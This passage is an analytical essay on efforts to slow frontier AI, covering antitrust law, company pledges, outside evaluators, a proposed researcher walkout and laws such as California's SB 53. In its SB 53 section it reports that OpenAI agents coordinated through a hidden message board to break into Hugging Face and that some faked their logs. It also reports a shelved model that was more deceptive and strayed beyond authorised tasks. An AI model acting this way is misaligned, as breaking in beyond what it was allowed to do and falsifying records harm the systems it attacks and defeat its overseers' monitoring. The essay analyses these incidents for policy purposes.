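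American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, so the employees' request itself looks legally safe.

Plaintiffs challenging an agreement among AI companies to slow down would have a useful precedent. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an American engineers' society's rule that forbade members to compete on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court said Congress should decide whether competition was bad for the public. AI companies that defended their agreement on safety grounds would get the same answer.

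Proving that there was an agreement will be harder. Three executives publicly welcomed an essay, but that is different from promising one another to delay particular models, and the essay's author had said that some forms of coordination would need government support. The plaintiffs must also show that customers lost something, yet the companies kept releasing new models that autumn. The suit may therefore fail, but it still makes coordination riskier because lawyers will advise executives to say less to one another.

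Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

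Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods or accident reports, which most likely raises few legal problems. It would help much less with an agreed limit on speed. Even if regulators promised not to sue, customers still could, as these four did. Only a statute could remove that risk, either by exempting such agreements or by imposing the limit itself.

### How company commitments have fared

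Until companies are allowed to agree on limits, each can only make promises about itself. Anthropic made the most important such promise in 2023, when it committed not to train more capable models unless its safety measures were adequate. In February 2026, it removed this unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped while its competitors raced ahead.

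His argument matches the ten-company example, and his signing the July letter five months later is at least consistent with it. But the same competition existed in 2023. Anthropic had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, and when they did not, it dropped its rule without ever having publicly paused because of it. A promise to stop regardless of what others do is informative only if the company keeps it when others do not stop.

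In November the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement in which it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February change. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including some who want AI to advance faster. Karpf had pointed out in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a strong reason not to stop.

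Amodei's essay of 30 November addresses much the same charge. He admits that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He argues that the strategy is justified because the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is weaker than the one Anthropic removed, because outsiders could compare the old safety measures with a published policy but cannot check what the company's leaders believe.

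OpenAI has provided a better example of restraint, making a real sacrifice that no law required. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety and one of the letter's signers, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

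The cost was limited, though. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a few weeks. A model that deceives its users is also a poor product, so the company had a commercial reason to hold it back. The case shows that a company can keep a commitment that briefly delays one product, but a promise to stop training while rivals continue would be much more expensive to keep.

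### Outsiders inside the companies

Both companies have since let in outside evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

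OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works in an agreed area and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements address a weakness in nearly every company commitment, which is that outsiders cannot see whether the company is keeping it. An evaluator inside the company can notice that staff skipped a test or that a model misbehaved months before its release. If rivals trusted the evaluators' reports, an agreement to slow down could also be easier to monitor, which would help with the secrecy that Fudenberg and Koh found damaging.

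But METR's staff have less power than bank examiners. Examiners work for a government agency that can fine a bank or order it to change, and the bank can't send them away. METR's staff can only report what they find, and a company that disliked their reports could decline to renew the arrangement. Evaluators who want to keep their access may hesitate to be harsh. The company's right to redact also matters most for the most embarrassing findings, because serious failures often involve details it can reasonably call confidential. Amodei asked governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's step, and such a requirement would solve the renewal problem.

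### A walkout that depends on numbers

Employees could also slow the companies directly by refusing to work, but a company can easily replace most people who refuse alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests a conditional pledge to avoid this problem. Researchers would promise to stop working to make models more capable for at least *K* months if at least *N* people at every frontier developer made the same promise.

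Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would confirm where each signer worked and publish a running count for each company without identifying the company. It would release the signers' names only if the pledge took effect. The proposal lists seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The biologists' decision not to create mirror life partly inspired it.

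Suppose the walkout, if it happens, is worth *b* to each employee whether or not they join, because everyone gains from the extra time. Joining costs *c* in lost pay and risk to the employee's job, and *b* is larger than *c*. For simplicity, assume there is only one company, so the pledge takes effect once *N* people sign.

| Other people who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing | Better choice |
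|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *N* − 1 | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| Exactly *N* − 1 | *b* − *c* | 0 | Sign |
| *N* or more | *b* − *c* | *b* | Don't sign |

The main appeal of a conditional pledge is in the first row, where too few people join, so nobody has to walk out and the employee loses nothing by signing. In the second row, the employee's signature decides whether the walkout happens, and the employee gains by signing. In the third, the walkout will happen anyway, so the employee does better to stay at work and let the others make the sacrifice.

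Nobody knows in advance which row will apply. Let *p* be the chance that exactly *N* − 1 others sign, and *q* the chance that *N* or more do. Signing then changes the employee's expected payoff by:

*p* × *b* − (*p* + *q*) × *c*

If *p* is 2%, *q* is 18% and the walkout would cost an employee $50,000, the expected cost of signing is 20% of $50,000, or $10,000. Signing gives the employee only a 2% chance of being pivotal, so it is worthwhile only if *b* is more than $500,000, ten times the cost of walking out. Someone who thinks AI may kill their family could easily value a slowdown that highly, but a mildly worried colleague would not.

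A second problem is that if everyone expects the pledge to fail, nobody has a reason to sign, and it does fail. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution for projects that benefit everyone but need many contributors. The organiser promises a bonus to everyone who signed if the project misses its target.

The bonus changes only the first row, where an employee who signs now gets the bonus instead of nothing. Employees who expect the pledge to fail therefore have a reason to sign, which makes failure less likely. In theory, exactly *N* people end up signing and the organiser never pays. In the example, there is an 80% chance that fewer than *N* − 1 others sign, so a $10,000 bonus has an expected value of $8,000. This reduces the expected cost of signing from $10,000 to $2,000, so *b* has to be only $100,000.

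The third row remains, so some people will still leave the sacrifice to others. The organiser can remove that row by setting *N* to the number of people eligible, because then no one can rely on enough others to sign. Signing becomes the better choice in every case, which is why Tabarrok called his idea a dominant assurance contract. However, a single employee who refuses to sign could then stop the whole walkout.

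A bonus suits a walkout less well than it suits the projects Tabarrok had in mind, because an organiser can collect the money his contributors promise, but nobody can enforce a researcher's promise to stop working. Someone could sign in the hope of a bonus and then stay at work if the pledge took effect. A bonus would also undermine one of the proposal's main benefits. Even if the pledge never took effect, it would show how many researchers are willing to make a sacrifice, but that count would mean much less if the organiser were paying them to sign.

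### What stands in the way

The condition that every company must reach *N* is the hardest to meet. If each of the seven had an independent 60% chance of reaching it, all seven would succeed 2.8% of the time. Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek may face government scrutiny and worse penalties than losing a job, so those two companies' chances are probably far lower. An organiser who promised signers a bonus if the pledge failed would then have to pay it nearly every time. If 200 people signed at each of the other five companies and nobody signed in China, a $10,000 bonus would cost $10 million.

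Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the pledge much more likely to take effect, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of helping China. Leaving out the slower American companies has a similar drawback. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the developers he trusts least are two to five months behind the leaders, so a long walkout would let them catch up unless their staff joined. On its first day, the July letter had only 18 signers from outside the four companies with the most signers, even though it asked nobody to stop work.

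Organisers also need to confirm where signers work without their employers finding out. Without verification, a few hundred false accounts could trigger the pledge or make the count meaningless. Organisers could send messages to signers' work email addresses, but the company can see those messages. The proposal acknowledges that there is probably no risk-free way to verify employment. OpenAI reportedly inspected its researchers' phones in 2026, which suggests that staff have good reason to be careful.

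Once the names became public, a company could dismiss the people on the list. American law protects many strikes over pay and working conditions, but probably not one over the speed of AI development. Foreign staff risk more than their colleagues because a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad. An organiser could reduce *c* by setting up a fund for lost pay and legal help, but the fund could not replace a lost visa.

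Finally, the walkout has to be large enough to matter, which is harder now that AI writes most of these companies' code. The proposal's author told a commenter that the laboratories still need their researchers, but that the researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact. Mowshowitz expects employees to lose their influence over time. The organisers would therefore need senior researchers, who also have the most money at stake.

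The mildest version of the pledge avoids some of these problems. If signers kept coming to work but did only safety research, they would keep their salaries and visas unless the company dismissed them. A company that had publicly endorsed a slowdown would be embarrassed to dismiss hundreds of people for starting one.

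## Rules that bind: frontier AI laws and votes on data centres

Several governments already had laws for frontier developers when the July letter appeared. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Unlike a pledge, these laws bind companies that never agreed to them. But the American laws mostly require companies to disclose how they are addressing risk, and they do not cover many of the newest models. In November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns took the cruder step of restricting the data centres that AI runs on.

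### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training such as fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

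Every frontier developer must:

- publish basic facts about each new frontier model on release, such as its intended uses
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also:

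- publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and protects its model weights, and then follow that framework
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

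Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. At its 2026 revenue target of $30 billion, OpenAI would earn $1 million in about 18 minutes. Several violations would add up to more, but the publicity of a lawsuit probably deters a company of this size more than the fine does.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards and holds the developer to them, without setting a safety standard of its own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design the safeguards and public bodies check their claims. The checking is the weaker part, because the state reviews the reports it receives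 but nobody is required to audit developers.

The act still improves on company commitments. Senator Scott Wiener's office said it codified promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, to create a level playing field. A developer that breaks its own published framework now breaks the law, but it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, but the act could at most have required the company to explain the change.

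### New York and the European Union

New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this version closely follows California's law in many respects but differs in others, including penalties. The table compares both state laws with the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

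| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for the heaviest |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
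| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The thresholds and deadlines come largely from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

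New York's law has two advantages over California's. It punishes repeat violations more heavily, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that large developers will pay for the office and that it may consider extra reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, once a year starting by 1 January 2027.

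The EU's law is by far the strictest of the three. A 3% fine on revenue of $30 billion would be $900 million, 900 times California's maximum for one violation. The European AI Office can also place a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in the top tier if it considers the model dangerous enough. The law also lists more harms, including violations of fundamental rights and serious disruption of infrastructure.

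Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further than California's and New York's in one respect, by requiring developers to use independent evaluators. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest standard among these states everywhere they operate, so the Illinois requirement could affect laboratories in San Francisco.

### The break-in that nobody had to report

SB 53 faced its first serious test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board set up by others, some 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs. At a state assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

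The reason is the act's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm: a death or injury after someone tampers with or steals model weights, a death or injury after a loss of control, or a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' faked logs look like deception, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills rather than their honesty. Snow's answer is therefore open to dispute. It depends on whether the deception showed a materially greater risk, which the act leaves the developer to judge first.

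The gap partly resulted from late changes to the bill. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments from September 2025 limited some kinds of critical incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

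Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He wrote the bill, so he is not a neutral judge, but it would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Outsiders learned about the attack only because OpenAI disclosed it and let METR and Redwood Research investigate. The terms of the investigation kept both groups from examining how well the company had responded.

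Enforcement has barely begun. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI seven weeks later. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) describes an investigation into incidents involving OpenAI and its models, and mentions monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general. There is no public record of a fine under SB 53.

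### When a frontier model falls below the threshold

A compute threshold misses dangerous models that fall below it. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

"Most" implies at least one model used more. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. Suppose it releases a new model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, including all later training. The table shows which of SB 53's duties would still apply.

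| Duty | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes, but the framework needs to cover only models above the threshold |
| Publish a report on releasing the new model | No |
| Report a critical safety incident involving the new model | No, the act only encourages it |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Only for models above the threshold |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Only for models above the threshold |
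| Make no false statements about following its framework | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes, for any general-purpose model |

The law therefore still covers the developer but largely does not cover its newest product. Anthropic could voluntarily include smaller models in its framework. Breaking that promise might then bring a penalty, because the act requires developers to comply with their frameworks, but no court has decided the question. If Anthropic had never trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, none of the act's duties would apply to it, including the protection for its staff.

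The same model would fall into the EU's top tier, because 6 × 10²⁵ is six times the European threshold. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations (two from xAI and one from OpenAI) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high, so its models may be further below California's threshold than estimated.

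The gap will widen if developers keep getting more ability from the same computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by three-quarters each year, a 2026 model would need only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a 2025 model that took 2 × 10²⁶, and the act would not cover it. Critics of SB 1047 warned in 2024 that a fixed threshold would eventually capture routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones that were dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 1047 also covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, so it might have missed the same models.

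Developers may learn what a model can do only after training it, so a workable compromise would be to test models above a lower compute threshold and use the results to decide which need safeguards.

### Whom else the laws miss

These laws are harder to apply to developers abroad. If a Chinese laboratory sells nothing in California but publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, the state's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from it. It may also stay below the threshold by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. CSIS notes that an early version of New York's bill covered distilled models, probably because of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, but the final law does not.

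The laws also mostly do not cover military use. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The law could not have stopped Google or OpenAI from accepting the Pentagon's terms.

### Whether any law changed a company's decision

On the evidence so far, SB 53 has mostly made companies write down what they were already doing. The legislature found that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported enough. The act therefore deserves credit for bringing the companies that lagged behind up to a common minimum and for making it riskier to lie.

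There is no public evidence that the act has stopped or delayed a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model fell short of the company's own standards. If those standards were part of its published framework, releasing the model would have exposed OpenAI to a penalty. The act may therefore have played some part in the decision, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

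A federal export control directive had a more direct effect. Issued on 12 June, it blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos could find software vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. The directive shows that a government can restrict a model quickly. But relying on that power is risky, because an order aimed at one company's products does not restrict its rivals and depends on the views of whoever is in office.

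### How opponents can undo the laws

Legislators can weaken a bill before it passes, as California's did with the penalty. In July 2025 they also amended SB 53 to include a duty to hire outside evaluators, then removed it before the final vote. New York dropped a similar duty from its bill, along with whistleblower protections.

Federal law can still pre-empt a state law that survives this, meaning it overrides the state law where the two conflict. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it. Congress had already considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework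 that would replace existing state laws and prevent new ones.

An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, but an act of Congress could override it. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Pre-emption would be reasonable if the federal law were stronger, since one national rule costs companies less to follow than fifty state rules. It would be harmful if Congress overrode state laws and put little in their place.

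### The proposals in Washington

No federal law yet governs frontier AI as a whole. Under a presidential order issued in June, companies may give the government early access to new models but do not have to. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still prefers federal regulation. He said he wants an institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI incident.

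In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

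If evaluators didn't need licences, a company could choose a friendly or incompetent one. A government that has to prove imminent catastrophe will often lose, because the evidence about a new model is uncertain and its developer holds most of it. Requiring the developer to show that a model is safe enough would give the government the advantage, but it would also let officials hold up harmless products.

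Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The wait matters most for the problem of racing because it is the only proposal that directly limits speed. It would give people time to find out whether the new model was trustworthy before it influenced the next one.

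David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*, meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, often by making it harder for newcomers to compete. The worry has some basis. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $30 billion pays 0.07% of its revenue, while one with $500 million pays 4%. Lawmakers can reduce this disadvantage by exempting small companies, and SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties.

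The compulsory wait could also favour the leaders. A company that is six months ahead loses half its lead if it alone must wait 90 days, but keeps all of it if its rivals must wait as long. Any rule that covers everyone has this effect, and without it the leaders would have less reason to accept a limit. In the history of these laws, the charge of regulatory capture is better supported where companies sought weaker rules. Industry lobbying came before a tenfold cut in SB 53's maximum penalty, and Anthropic's draft would have displaced stronger state rules.

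Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. Unless some Republicans join them, the next binding rules are more likely to come from the states.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But local communities usually keep control of their land, and AI needs a lot of it. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

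These votes gave individuals far more influence over a binding rule than a boycott or an open letter would. Suppose 2,000 other people vote in a town, and the number in favour of a restriction is equally likely to be anything from 800 to 1,200. One of those 401 results is a tie, so a single voter has about a 1 in 400 chance of deciding the outcome. In a state with 10 million voters, with support equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60% as in the town, the chance would be about 1 in 2 million.

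Few of the voters seem to have been thinking about loss of control over AI. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Blocking a data centre reduces the computing power available for AI by the same amount whether a town does it to protect its water supply or out of fear of AI.

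Voters' motives affect how long a restriction on data centres lasts and how far it spreads. Voters who objected to their bills may change their minds if the developer offers to pay for its own power station, recycle its cooling water or fund the local school. These concessions would not satisfy someone who thinks the AI models themselves are dangerous. Voters with local complaints also have no reason to object when the company builds in the next county.

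Many rejected data centre projects will probably move to another county. The four largest technology companies alone plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure in 2026, so a company that loses one site has a strong reason to look for another, in the United States or abroad. Such moves again offset the effect of a local refusal, to a degree that depends on how many communities refuse.

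CNBC's count of measures doesn't show how much computing they stopped. Data centres use 4.4% of American electricity, an average of about 20 gigawatts. If that share triples by 2028, as forecasters expect, demand will grow by roughly 40 gigawatts. If each of the 40 restrictions kept out a 100-megawatt project, which is a generous assumption, together they would have stopped 4 gigawatts, a tenth of the expected growth. If companies then built three-quarters of that capacity elsewhere, the lasting reduction would be 1 gigawatt, or 2.5% of the expected growth.

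These inputs are guesses, and some of the measures may not have concerned any planned project. Even a lasting loss of 2.5% would only slightly delay the largest companies, which could give up less valuable work before they cut back on training. Local votes also apply to data centres regardless of whether they would train AI models or store hospital records.

If hundreds of counties passed similar restrictions, sites with enough power would become scarce, and the delay could be substantial. The votes may matter more for showing politicians that opposing the AI industry can be popular.

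### What moved the legislators

California legislators faced several kinds of pressure over AI laws, and insiders had some influence. An analysis of SB 1047 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee opens with the "Right to Warn" letter and presents the bill as a way to strengthen the weak obligations that the letter's signers had described.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group of AI specialists. Senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand SB 53 in July 2025, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. This probably made the bill easier for Newsom to sign, since a veto would have meant rejecting his own advisers. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's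 bill analysis. It passed the Senate by 37 votes to none and the Assembly by 45 to 7.

Opponents were influential too. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address "hypothetical", and he vetoed the bill soon afterwards. Mission Local treats the letter as a cause of the veto, but OpenAI and other companies were also lobbying him against the bill.

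The effect of political donations is harder to judge. Wiener's 2026 campaign for Congress benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. He had been writing AI safety bills for more than two years by then, so the donors were more likely rewarding his position than creating it. Their money may still have helped keep a sympathetic legislator in politics.

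Accounts of SB 53 contain little about ordinary constituents. A few dozen insiders, researchers and campaigners seem to have mattered more than any mass movement, so people with relevant knowledge may have more influence over such laws than other people do.

The incidents of 2026 led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, to seek stricter regulation when these arguments had not. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 within weeks of disclosing the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that these had not triggered the law either.

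On 7 December Bauer-Kahan, who had questioned state officials in August, introduced AB 1 to strengthen SB 53. Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that a company can devote to AI research and delay the use of new models for that research. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both bills in *RTFB* and writes that SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier. Neither bill has yet faced the lobbying and amendments that SB 53 went through.
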